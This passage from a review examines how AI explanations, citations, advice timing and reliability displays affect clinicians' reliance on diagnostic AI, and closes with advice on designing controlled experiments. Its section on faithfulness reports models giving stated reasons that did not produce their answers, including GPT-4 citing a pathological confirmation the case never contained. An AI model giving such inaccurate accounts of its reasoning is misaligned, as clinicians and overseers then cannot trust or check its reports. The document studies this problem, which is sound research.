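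The physicians also rejected much of the AI's correct advice. With AI help, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right on 79% of the images. The right diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time, so many of them seem to have listed the AI's suggestion but ranked it below their own. People who discount all advice will resist wrong advice even when they don't recognise that it's wrong.

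Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right, and found more of them among the students. But accuracy was so low that this label measures skill as well as deference. A physician with an 11.5% chance of being right on each image has about a three-in-four chance of misdiagnosing all two or three images that the AI got wrong, even without looking at the AI's answers, and will then count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate on their own, since a better reader is more likely to get one of those images right and so avoid the label.

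Written explanations helped physicians least, raising first-choice accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. The 8.1-point difference could be due to chance (interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 better). In the written explanations' favour, physicians who were more accurate also tended to be more confident after reading them (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI), even when the AI was wrong. This correlation can occur even if the group as a whole is overconfident, so it is a weaker measure than the calibration error described earlier, but a display that made physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy would be useful.

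Xu and colleagues also varied the order of diagnosis and advice. Half of the participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, and the other half saw the advice first and reconsidered after it disappeared. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, differing by 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 points for physicians. Columbia DBMI nevertheless reports that physicians deferred more when the advice came first, particularly when it came with a written explanation. In the preprint, the share of deferential physicians in that condition was 19 points higher. With about 19 physicians in each combination of display and order, that difference is roughly four people, and the measure is the doubtful one just described. The result is a reason to test the order of advice properly and not to rely on physicians' resilience.

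### Citations that seem to support the answer

In the citation study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians who treat skin disease each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer from a system called CORA and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. CORA searches guidelines and a dermatology textbook, checks whether it has found enough, and searches up to twice more if it hasn't. It then passes the ten best passages to a language model (Llama-4 Scout in this study), which answers the question and lists the passages it used.

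With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so it was more accurate than the physicians using it.

The interesting part is how their decisions varied with their opinion of the citations.

| Physicians' behaviour | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
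|---|---|---|
| First wrong, CORA right: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| First right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Adding up the rows gives the two reliance measures for the whole study:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{93+17}{121+50} = \frac{110}{171} = 64.3\%, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{8+23}{23+25} = \frac{31}{48} = 64.6\%.$$

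These percentages look balanced, and their sum exceeds 100% by 29 points, so the physicians had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. The columns show that this ability often failed when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer. Physicians then gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no citation seemed to support the wrong answer.

The physicians' judgement of the citations had some value. In the disagreements that could affect the outcome, they saw support for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. But when they saw support, they changed their answers nearly as often when CORA was wrong (65%) as when it was right (77%). They seem to have mostly checked the passage and done little to check the answer.

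Whether that was a mistake depends on the standard. Where physicians saw support and either they or CORA had the right answer, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases. Guo and colleagues' reasoning implies that a physician who knew this would do well to follow CORA every time and accept being wrong in the other 23. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and a physician who takes it for proof has no reason to order a test or ask a colleague.

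The physicians judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer after seeing that answer, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomize which answers had supporting citations. A physician already persuaded by the answer may then find support in the passage, in which case her change of mind caused the rating. Difficult questions could also produce the pattern, because when a wrong option is tempting, some passages are likely to seem to support it and physicians are likely to be unsure of their own answers. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are observational. Every physician also saw citations, so nobody knows how the same answers would have fared without them, or how much of the rise in accuracy came from a second look at the question. The lower RSR is based on 23 decisions, with an interval from 17% to 53%. Even the top of that interval is well below 92%, so the association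 is probably real, but its cause is unknown.

Several features of the study should have made the physicians more careful than they would be in a clinic. They had to judge every citation before they could change an answer, and a language model had highlighted the relevant sentences. They didn't see the names of the guidelines, which might have given the citations more authority. The questions also came only from the 45.5% of the question bank for which CORA classified the retrieved evidence as sufficient. A system in daily use would have to answer the remaining questions too.

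### Faithfulness of the written reasons

None of these experiments tested whether the findings named in an explanation produced the diagnosis. Because of how the researchers generated the text, the named findings could not have produced the diagnosis in one experiment, and it is doubtful that they did in the others.

In the skin study, the classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V was given the photograph and asked to explain that diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, so it could give only plausible reasons, not the classifier's actual ones. The prompt also asked only for reasons, which left no place in the output to point out that the photograph contradicted the diagnosis, if it did.

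Spitzer and colleagues had GPT-4 make the diagnosis and write the argument for it together. The step-by-step explanation they print begins with the correct diagnosis, melanoma, and gives the findings afterwards, so the written findings can't have led to the diagnosis. Under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", the explanation cites the removal of the patient's eye. The case description says only that surgeons removed the eye to relieve pain and obtain tissue. It gives no laboratory result, so GPT-4 had no pathological confirmation to cite.

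CORA found its passages before it answered, so they could have influenced the answer, but the benchmark results suggest that they often made little difference. On 2,207 multiple-choice questions like those the physicians saw, searching raised Llama 4's accuracy by only 1.4 points. Llama 4 could probably produce most of these answers from its training alone, so the citations show where a reader can check an answer more than where it came from. On questions from case reports published after the model's training, searching added 10.9 points, so the passages were more often the source of those answers.

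Newer models write long intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) explain that this text becomes part of the model's input and can improve its answer, but they cite studies in which it did not always represent how the model arrived at its output. Users often see only a summary of the reasoning, sometimes written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing". A clinician may therefore be reading a paraphrase of an unreliable account. The paper is a conceptual argument with no original measurements, and it does not estimate how often the stated reasons for a diagnosis fail to reflect how the model reached it.

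A developer could estimate how much a particular product's diagnoses depend on the reasons it gives. If the explanation lists long-standing blindness as evidence of melanoma, she can delete the blindness from the case and run the model again. If the diagnosis and its stated confidence stay the same over many such cases, they don't depend on the reasons given. For citations, she can withhold the cited passage and see whether the answer changes. As with heat maps, one case proves little, because several findings may each be enough for the diagnosis.

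Spitzer and colleagues concede that unfaithful explanations do little to help verify a model's reasoning. A radiologist can still check each of the explanation's claims about the patient against the scan, but the adherence figures give some reason to doubt that the radiologists did this. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it in 94.0% of readings if the step-by-step explanation contained errors and in 90.8% if it did not. Radiologists who were checking the steps should have hesitated more over the faulty ones. With the plain answer, faulty reasoning did lower adherence, from 90.1% to 81.2%. There were few cases of each kind, however, and following a right diagnosis for bad reasons does no harm.

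### Why fluent text persuades, and whom

The lay people in the skin study were also insensitive to the quality of the explanations, which three dermatologists had rated for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, written text had its clearest advantage over the other displays among the low-rated explanations, at 11.7 points over heat maps and 9.2 over similar cases. Xu and colleagues think written explanations are persuasive because they tell a complete story, whereas readers have to interpret the colours of a heat map themselves.

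They also found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease. In one case, the classifier labeled an irregular but harmless mole a melanoma, and the text included the roughly accurate observation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half." A line-by-line fact-check might have found nothing to correct, because the mistake lay in the weight given to each sign. A reader who has just learned that melanomas are asymmetrical has no way to judge that weight, unlike a dermatologist who has seen hundreds of irregular but harmless moles.

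Text seems to do most harm when readers have nothing independent to compare it with, which may partly explain why the three experiments differ. The radiologists had the scans in front of them and an average of 13.6 years of experience, and written steps did not make them follow wrong advice more often than a plain answer did. The lay people had only a short tutorial, and written reasons misled them more than any other display. The physicians in the citation study had expertise, but the questions and evidence were both text, so they could check anything they didn't remember only against the cited passage. The primary care physicians should fall somewhere in between, but the experiment can't show where.

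Length alone doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-4's lists were longer than its step-by-step explanations (209 words against 189), yet radiologists followed wrong lists more than twice as often as wrong explanations. The presence of evidence may matter more than length. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised lay people's trust in an answer even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

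This way of reconciling the results is still a conjecture, because the experiments differ in almost every other way. Only the skin study randomly assigned people to different displays of the same classifier's diagnoses, and its result is clear for lay people but not for physicians. The radiologists' result depends on four wrong step-by-step diagnoses, and a few additional persuasive errors could have changed it.

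Lack and colleagues recommend that developers stop asking models to give users reasons. The skin study supports this for products aimed at patients, at least until someone shows that a particular explanation helps people reject wrong advice. The case is weaker for specialists, because the step-by-step text did no measurable harm and may have done some good. Chanda and colleagues would keep citations but add a warning when the search found little and a label that distinguishes sources that prove the answer from sources that only cover the same subject. Another language model would probably have to assign that label, and a false "proves the answer" could do more damage than an unlabelled citation. Chanda and colleagues also propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, and no passages.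 A designer who wants to add the label could include it as another condition.

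## When advice appears and what the clinician must do first

A label warning that a citation is weak evidence is useful only if the clinician reads it before making up her mind. Designers can therefore influence decisions without changing the explanation, by choosing when the advice appears, what the clinician must do before seeing it, what she learns about the AI's reliability, and which cases come with advice.

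### Before or after the clinician's own diagnosis

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A radiologist who reads the AI's "no pneumothorax" before looking at the film may search it less carefully, and she has no diagnosis of her own to compare with the AI's. If she commits to a diagnosis first, she can easily see when the two differ, which gives her a reason to look again.

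But a clinician who answers before seeing the AI's advice can also anchor on her own answer and ignore good advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then see an AI's answer, then see an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to only 49.8%, although the on-screen description put the AI's accuracy at about 76%. The odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale. The explanation raised confidence but not accuracy.

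In the second experiment, 100 new participants solved harder puzzles, and most of them saw the AI's answer from the start. Those who did were right on 53.5% to 60.5% of the puzzles, depending on the display, compared with 24.6% for people without AI and 60% for the AI alone. Early advice closed at least four-fifths of the gap between people and the AI, while late advice in the first experiment closed about a third. This comparison is rough because the puzzles and participants differed. But when the early advice was wrong, participants found the right answer only 16% to 38% of the time.

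Experiments with clinicians have found a smaller difference. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, the order of advice barely changed physicians' final accuracy. In the Milan mammography experiment, altered recommendations misled radiologists who saw no heat maps in about a third of readings, whether the recommendation came before or after their own decision, so committing to a diagnosis first gave them little protection.

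### Early and late advice in sleep scoring

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, varied both when advice appeared and whether it came with explanations. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep visible in the brain's electrical activity (EEG). Each scored about three hours of sleep from each of four patients. For two patients, the scorers saw the AI's suggestions from the start. For the other two, they marked the recording without the AI, then revised their marks with its help. In each pair, one recording came with suggestions alone and the other added explanations, which showed the AI's confidence over time, its decision threshold, and the signals that had influenced its suggestions.

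The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of marks that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of true arousals that the scorer marked):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| When the AI's help appeared | Explanations | F1, AI alone | F1, scorers with AI | Scorers' F1 relative to the AI's | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | No | 0.74 | 0.58 | 78% | 18 |
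| From the start | Yes | 0.64 | 0.54 | 84% | 36 |
| After a manual pass | No | 0.75 | 0.52 | 69% | 38 |
| After a manual pass | Yes | 0.66 | 0.59 | 90% | 66 |

Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% (95% interval 20% to 40%) when they came after a manual pass. That figure compares the scorers' performance relative to the AI's, which was 90% with explanations and 69% without. The scorers' own F1 rose by only about 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59. The rest of the improvement arises because the AI did worse on the recording that came with explanations, which raised the scorers' relative score. When help came from the start, the scorers' F1 was lower with explanations than without, but their relative score was higher.

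Dividing by the AI's score is meant to correct for differences between recordings, but it assumes that a recording is harder for people in the same proportion as it is for the AI. In each condition, all eight scorers also worked on the same recording, so nobody can separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the patient.

The result on timing has the same problem and a second one. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose sleep disorders, and scorers counted too few in every condition. The undercount was about 24 percentage points smaller when the AI's help came after a manual pass. However, scorers who revised their own work added many arousals and rarely deleted any, so a second pass raises a low count, and might have done so without any AI.

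All of these scores use hospital staff's annotations from routine care as the standard, and the same annotations were used to train the AI. Kraft and colleagues built a second standard from the unaided marks of the eight scorers and the original annotator. Against this consensus, the scorers' average F1 was 0.57 both before and after the AI's help. Summed across the eight scorers, the published counts show that the revisions added a net 101 arousals that matched the consensus and a net 273 that did not.

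The first standard favours the AI, and the second favours unaided scorers because it contains their own marks. The annotators also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance (a kappa of about 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the correct marks for this task are uncertain.

One scorer shows how both orders can fail. After a manual pass, they accepted so many suggestions that their marks unsupported by the consensus rose from 156 to 236. When bare suggestions appeared from the start, they checked only the stretches the AI had flagged and finished in five minutes. The resulting count was the most accurate in the group because the AI happened to do well on that recording. If the AI had missed arousals, the scorer would have missed them too.

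Six of the eight scorers preferred to have the AI's help from the start, though one of them called it somewhat tempting for newcomers. Reviewing with the AI after a manual pass took about twice as long as having its help from the start. Explanations roughly doubled the time again, partly because the study required scorers to engage with them. The scorers rated the explanations 8.5 out of 10 for plausibility, even though the AI's summary ranked breathing movements and pulse as its most important signals and scoring guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the EEG.

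Having clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's makes most sense when they would do a full reading anyway, because it then adds only the time needed to record the answer. It makes least sense for urgent findings. If software moves a suspected pneumothorax to the top of the reading list, the radiologist can already infer the AI's result from the film's position, so hiding the result only delays her.

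### Forcing the clinician to think

Asking for a diagnosis first is one form of cognitive forcing, in which the interface interrupts the habit of accepting an answer. Other forms make the user wait for the advice or ask to see it. Researchers who study AI advice usually trace the idea to a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues. According to Kraft and colleagues, users in that study often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface forced them to deliberate.

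The two designs that Ud Din and colleagues credit with improving safety are later clinical versions of this idea. Both come from Federico Cabitza and his co-workers in Milan, so neither result has independent support.

The first design is "frictional", meaning it deliberately slows the clinician down. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) replaced the usual advice and explanation with what they call pro-hoc explanations, one for each possible outcome. A radiologist would see an example of a film with the disease and one without it, and decide which her patient's film resembles. Because the system makes no recommendation, she cannot follow a wrong one, but she also loses the benefit of correct ones.

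That loss matters when judging the result. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points among 16 readers, or one extra correct decision in about 48. In the neurosurgery study described earlier, an ordinary AI prediction raised accuracy by 5.2 points. The tasks differed, so the figures don't show which display is better, but a design that removes over-reliance can still leave more patients with a wrong diagnosis than ordinary advice would. According to Ud Din and colleagues, specialists gained most.

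The "judicial" design gives clinicians the AI's arguments for and against a diagnosis and leaves the verdict to them. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) compared this design with a conventional display of a single prediction. They report a significant improvement for experienced users on complex cases (p = 0.045). Confidence also rose most on complex cases (p = 0.034).

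The evidence is thin because only 10 clinicians took part and the accuracy result concerns only some of them on some of the cases. Testing the design separately for experienced and less experienced users, on simple and on complex cases, would take four tests. If the design had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 19%. Less experienced users benefited less, which Cabitza and colleagues attribute to mental load. If they are right, the design gives the least help to the clinicians who have the most trouble recognising wrong advice.

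A balanced presentation can also mislead. If the AI gives one diagnosis a 95% probability and the other 5%, two arguments of equal length make the case look closer than it is. A language model can write a persuasive argument for almost any diagnosis, so a clinician who was right may give the opposing argument too much weight. Showing the probability next to each argument would reduce this risk but bring back the recommendation the design was supposed to remove.

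A debate among AI agents may also reassure clinicians who haven't followed it. *CHORAL* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents interpret a patient's self-collected health data and which displays their disagreements. One clinician said that with a single-agent version, she had to work out which part of the reasoning she disagreed with. But some participants were more comfortable using the system as a reference because they could see that it included several perspectives, even when they had not inspected every step. The average rating of how far participants would rely on it rose from 4.34 to 4.68, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). The study did not establish whether clinicians caught more errors.

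Friction slows every case, including the many where the AI is right. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations were about 190 words long. At 240 words a minute, a second argument of that length takes about 48 seconds to read, or 40 minutes over 50 patients. With that much extra reading, clinicians will probably start to skip it, much as people click through repeated warnings. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 imaging studies, none of which followed clinicians for long enough to show whether their attention to explanations fades.

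### Telling the clinician how reliable the AI is

A display can show the clinician when to be careful instead of slowing her down on every case. The simplest way is to state the AI's overall accuracy ("right on 92% of films"). This helps her decide whether to use the AI at all, but not whether to trust its advice about a particular patient.

In the earlier example of well-exposed and dark films, a radiologist who knows only that the AI is right in most disagreements should always follow it, which makes her right in 80 of the 120. If she also knows how often the AI is right on each kind of film, she can be right in 104.

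In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance described in one of five ways. Stating overall accuracy, which they call the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Describing the AI's performance on past cases similar to the current one did improve them, and was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants did not report understanding the system any better. The paper's summary addresses physicians but does not say whether the participants were clinicians, so the result is a reason to test the idea on clinicians but is not evidence about them.

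To produce such a figure, software can find the past films most similar to the new one, as a similar-case display does, and count how often the AI was right on them. This requires an archive with enough similar local films whose diagnoses are confirmed. If the AI was right on 18 of 20 similar films, for example, its true accuracy on films of that kind could be from about 70% to 97%.

The more serious weakness is how the software judges similarity. If it uses the same network that makes the diagnosis, and that network mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a lung, the software will match the film to past films of real pneumothorax that the AI diagnosed correctly. The display will then show high reliability for a wrong answer. Choosing similar films by features that don't depend on the network, such as exposure, type of equipment and the patient's position, would avoid some of these failures.

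Most products already have a confidence score for each case. The score rises and falls with the AI's certainty, so clinicians can use it to spot doubtful cases but not confident mistakes. In one clinical study reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with AI suggestions. The researchers added detail to the suggestions in steps, from confidence scores to maps of the tumour's location and then to enhanced maps that also showed confidence. Accuracy was lower with the added detail than with the simplest form of the suggestion, but that overall decline does not show whether confidence scores alone do harm.

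### Matching the support to the task

The best form of support may depend on what kind of evidence the clinician can check. In the second puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's probability for every possible answer overcame 37.5% of its errors, compared with 16.2% for those who read an explanation from a language model. The difference among the displays fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), and no display clearly improved accuracy over the AI's bare answer.

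A third experiment, with 80 people answering logic questions from the American law school admission test, had nearly the opposite result. People shown a language model's written explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those shown only the AI's answer, 55.5% for those shown explanations by human experts and 47.0% for those shown probabilities. The AI was right on 60% of the questions, so only the group with the model's explanations did better than the AI alone. That group also corrected the most AI errors, 47.5%.

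Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should match the support to the task. Their experiments fit that conclusion but don't isolate the task as the cause. The written explanations and the probabilities for the visual puzzles came from two different AI models, which presumably made different mistakes, whereas a single, newer model produced both for the logic questions. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error recovery on the logic questions, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them. Still, the 24-point gap between the explanation and the bare answer is large enough to take seriously.

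A logic question contains everything needed to check the answer, so a reader can find the faulty step in a bad argument. But the dermatology experiment showed that a written explanation of an image can describe a mole accurately and still give a sign too much weight, a mistake that only experience reveals. Written arguments should therefore help most with questions such as whether two drugs interact or whether a patient meets a guideline's criteria, provided that the full criteria are on the screen. For images, a mark that the clinician can look inside is a better first choice. This remains a hypothesis because no experiment has compared the two kinds of task with the same clinicians and the same AI.

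### Showing advice or explanations only in some cases

In every display, the developer decides what to leave out by setting the threshold above which a finding appears. In the sleep study, Kraft and colleagues set a low threshold so that the AI would miss few arousals. They assumed that scorers would discard the false ones, but the scorers mostly did not. With a higher threshold, the AI alone would have reached an F1 of 0.59 against the consensus, slightly above the 0.57 that scorers achieved with its help. The 0.59 is optimistic because Kraft and colleagues chose that threshold using the test data. Four of the eight scorers wanted a higher threshold, partly because the false suggestions slowed them down, but six did not want to adjust it themselves.

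Explanations can also stay hidden until the clinician asks for them. This saves time on routine cases and avoids showing her a persuasive image when she has no doubts. The design fails when she should have doubts but doesn't, because she won't ask for the explanation. In the study of the AICare system, junior clinicians explored the underlying data less than senior ones, although they had more to learn from it. Researchers also can't judge such a feature by comparing cases with and without the explanation opened, because clinicians open it more often when a case is difficult.

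The software can also show the explanation only when the clinician and the AI disagree, which is when clinicians say they most want one. The software has to know the clinician's answer first, so this design still has the drawbacks of making her commit to one. Some breast-screening software uses a similar "safety net" prompt. In the earlier example of 400 decisions, the explanation would appear in 120 cases instead of 400. But the radiologist and the AI agreed on a wrong answer in 40 of the other 280, and the absence of a prompt will probably make her more confident in all 280.

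The software could also withhold its advice when it is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues calculated how a related rule would have changed accuracy in their puzzle experiment. The rule accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's leading option was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. It would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The published percentages correspond to 23 more right answers where the AI was right and 5 fewer where it was wrong. The gain came from overruling people who had rejected good advice, so the rule is closer to automation than to decision support. No participant used the rule as an interface, and the answers it kept came from people who had already seen the AI's probabilities.

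The evidence for all three forms of selective display is indirect, because none of the clinical experiments described here randomly assigned clinicians to see explanations always, on request or only on disagreement, or to have uncertain advice withheld.

Withholding uncertain advice changes which errors radiologists see. Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 films, and the software withholds its 200 least certain answers, 60 of which are wrong. Radiologists then see 800 answers, 40 of them wrong, so the error rate of the displayed advice falls from 10% to 5%. But the AI is confident in those 40 wrong answers, and radiologists who have learned that displayed advice is nearly always right may question them less. Radiologists also read the 200 hardest films without the 140 right answers the AI would have given. A blank screen could reassure them, so the software should state that the AI is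 too uncertain to advise.

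## Designing a controlled experiment on an explanation feature

Few published experiments show whether a new display is safe, so a developer who wants to know will usually have to run one. Suppose a hospital's software already displays "pneumothorax, 87%" or "no pneumothorax", and its developers are considering adding a heat map. They have to decide on the hypothesis first, then the arms, the films and the readers, because no statistical method can fix an experiment with the wrong arms.

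### One hypothesis

The researchers first write down one comparison and one outcome. The safety question is whether radiologists who see the heat map more often abandon their own correct answers when the AI is wrong. The outcome is therefore RSR, and the comparison is between the same AI advice with and without the heat map.

Committing to this in advance stops the researchers from picking the most flattering result later. Four arms allow six pairwise comparisons. Even if the arms did not differ, the chance of at least one comparison reaching p < 0.05 would be about 20%, and every additional outcome raises that chance. The researchers can also report accuracy, confidence and reading time if they label them secondary.

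They also have to decide how large a fall in RSR would matter. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, generally recommend starting from the smallest clinically important difference. A study sized to detect only the difference found in a pilot can miss smaller ones that still harm patients. The calculations below use a fall from 80% to 65%. In the earlier hospital example, where only the radiologist is right in 20 of every 1,000 decisions, that fall would add three harmful reversals per 1,000.

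### Four arms

The experiment needs four arms: no AI, advice alone, advice with an uninformative explanation, and advice with the real explanation. The two explanations should be equally long.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Advice alone against no AI | The advice, plus the effect of believing that one has help |
| Uninformative explanation against advice alone | Having any explanation at all |
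| Real explanation against uninformative explanation | The content of the explanation |
| Real explanation against advice alone | The whole feature (the primary comparison) |

People can perform better because they believe they have help. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), participants performed better and faster with a fake AI, even when the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly. A study that compares only "explainable AI" with unaided clinicians cannot separate this effect from the effects of the advice and the explanation. Radiologists in the arm without AI should also answer each case twice, to show how often people change their minds without advice.

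Psychologists call an uninformative explanation placebic. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), a study of a nutrition app, placebic explanations raised trust and perceived understandability about as much as real ones. But in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people learning to solve chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after real explanations than after placebic ones.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used a placebic control with written explanations of energy forecasts. The explanations made the language models that served as judges more confident but no more accurate. Comparison with the control indicated that the added confidence came from the presence of text, regardless of its content. This result is a reason to include a placebic control in a clinical experiment, but it provides little evidence about clinicians themselves.

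A placebic explanation can be difficult to make. For written advice, researchers can restate the patient's age, history and type of scan in as many words as the real explanation, without connecting any of it to the diagnosis. For a heat map, they could use one from another patient. But if that map highlights the stomach, radiologists will conclude that the AI has made a mistake, and the arm will measure the effect of a bad explanation. An average of many pneumothorax maps looks more natural, but it shows radiologists where a pneumothorax usually lies. A small pilot can check for both problems. If radiologists judge the advice more accurately with the placebic map than with no map, the map contains information.

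### The same advice in every arm

Each film must come with the same finding, percentage and wording in all three AI arms. Spitzer and colleagues used separate prompts, which prevented this. With a language model, researchers can keep the advice the same by saving one full answer and deleting the reasoning for the advice-only arm. Asking the model to explain a saved diagnosis would also keep the advice the same, but the explanation would be post hoc.

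Reading time can also confound the comparison. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, the plain answers averaged 63 words and the step-by-step explanations 189, so one group had three times as much to read. People who spend longer on a case may diagnose it better whatever the text contains, and the placebic arm is included to measure this effect.

### Right and wrong advice, right and wrong explanations

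An AI's explanation can be accurate when its diagnosis is wrong, or the reverse. Researchers should therefore record the accuracy of each separately and, where they can, vary them separately. Otherwise they cannot tell whether clinicians are responding to a wrong diagnosis or to an inaccurate explanation.

A real system may not produce every combination of correct or incorrect diagnosis and explanation. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 never gave a wrong step-by-step diagnosis with a correct explanation. Researchers can create the missing combinations themselves, and *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) lists manipulating an explanation's correctness as an option for such experiments. But clinicians may rarely see these combinations in practice. In the Milan mammography experiment, for example, the altered recommendation probably conflicted with an unaltered heat map.

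Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, give the opposing argument, in favor of simulated advice. The images that a real model gets wrong may differ systematically from those it gets right, for example by being harder for people too. Such a difference would confound a comparison between right and wrong advice, but not one between displays, because every arm uses the same films. The model's own mistakes are therefore the better choice for testing the primary hypothesis, and researchers can keep constructed combinations for a secondary study of why the heat map works or fails.

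### Films that leave room for a change

An explanation cannot raise accuracy much on films that nearly every radiologist already reads correctly (a ceiling effect), and bad advice cannot lower it much on films that nearly everyone misreads (a floor effect). In either case, the experiment will find "no effect", but that result is not evidence about the display.

RSR can be measured only when a clinician's first answer is right, and RAIR only when it is wrong, so cases of moderate difficulty suit the two measures best. Suppose each radiologist reads 20 films and the AI is wrong on three. If radiologists are right on two-thirds of the films unaided, each provides an average of two decisions for RSR and between five and six for RAIR. If they are right on 95%, the RAIR figure drops to 0.85. If they are right on only 11.5%, the baseline for physicians in the dermatology experiment, and each sees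 two or three wrong predictions, collecting 138 decisions for RSR would take about 480 physicians per arm.

Researchers can reasonably aim for films that a separate group of radiologists reads correctly 50% to 80% of the time in a pilot. Expert ratings of difficulty are easier to collect but are only a rough guide. Spitzer and colleagues had three radiologists rate their cases, then left out those they considered too easy or too difficult, but eight of the remaining 20 still had the lowest difficulty rating. Pilot results for a single film are also imprecise. If seven out of ten readers get a film right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Researchers should use the pilot to set the average difficulty and not rely on the figure for any single film.

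### How many seeded errors

Only the films with wrong advice can contribute to RSR. If the AI is wrong on 5% of films at the hospital, a realistic set of 20 contains one error. Adding more errors would provide more data, but people search differently when they expect to find errors.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among similar shapes. In the ordinary block, 25 of 250 images contained a T. In the other block, the researchers added 50 images and told students after each added image whether it had contained a T. Half of the added images did in one version of the experiment, and all of them did in another. With the added images, students found more of the targets in the original 250 and took longer to decide that an image had none (2.99 seconds rather than 2.76). A later experiment suggested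 that the added targets helped more by making targets seem more common than through the feedback. Seeded errors could affect radiologists in the same way, even if nobody tells them which advice was wrong.

Matzen and colleagues found the corresponding effect for AI mistakes. They varied the accuracy of a simulated detector from 50% to 95%, and participants were less likely to notice its errors when it was very accurate. The participants were online workers doing a letter search, so the size of the effect in radiology is unknown. But if the effect runs in the same direction there, a study with many seeded errors would make clinicians look safer than they are at work.

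Researchers often enrich the share of patients with disease as well. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* used 500 cases, half of them cancers, whereas real screening finds a handful of cancers per 1,000 women. Enrichment may change how clinicians behave, since Becker and colleagues' students detected a larger share of the targets when targets seemed more common. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, point out that prevalence does not affect sensitivity and specificity, but that is true of the formulas and not always of the people being tested. They also say that such studies aim to compare conditions, not to measure clinicians' absolute performance. This is a fair defence if enrichment changes behaviour equally in every arm, but it may not, since a vigilant radiologist might check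 the film and ignore the heat map.

Practice cases can cause the same problem. According to *Check the box!*, a paper on personnel selection, people who had seen a system make errors during training later checked its output more. Readers should learn to use the software before the study begins, as Petrick and colleagues say, but the AI should make errors at the same rate on the practice films as on the main set, and every arm with AI should get the same practice films.

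Three errors in 20 films is a defensible compromise. The researchers should place the errors at random and tell radiologists in every arm that the AI can be wrong, without stating an error rate that differs from the study's actual rate. If resources allow, they should give some radiologists a set with a lower error rate to see whether the heat map's effect changes.

### Assigning displays to radiologists

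Each radiologist can use one display throughout or several in turn. The second design, a crossover, compares each radiologist with herself, which removes differences in skill between radiologists from the comparison. Hillis and Schartz calculated the sample sizes for both designs in a study of MRI scans of the aorta. To detect the same difference in AUROC, a design with separate readers for each kind of image needed 20 radiologists and 2,700 readings, while a design in which every radiologist read both kinds needed eight radiologists and 2,144 readings.

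The saving comes with two risks. Radiologists may remember a film they have already read, so researchers often leave at least a month between readings, as *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* explains. These gaps can make a study very long. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs on four occasions between September 2020 and January 2022.

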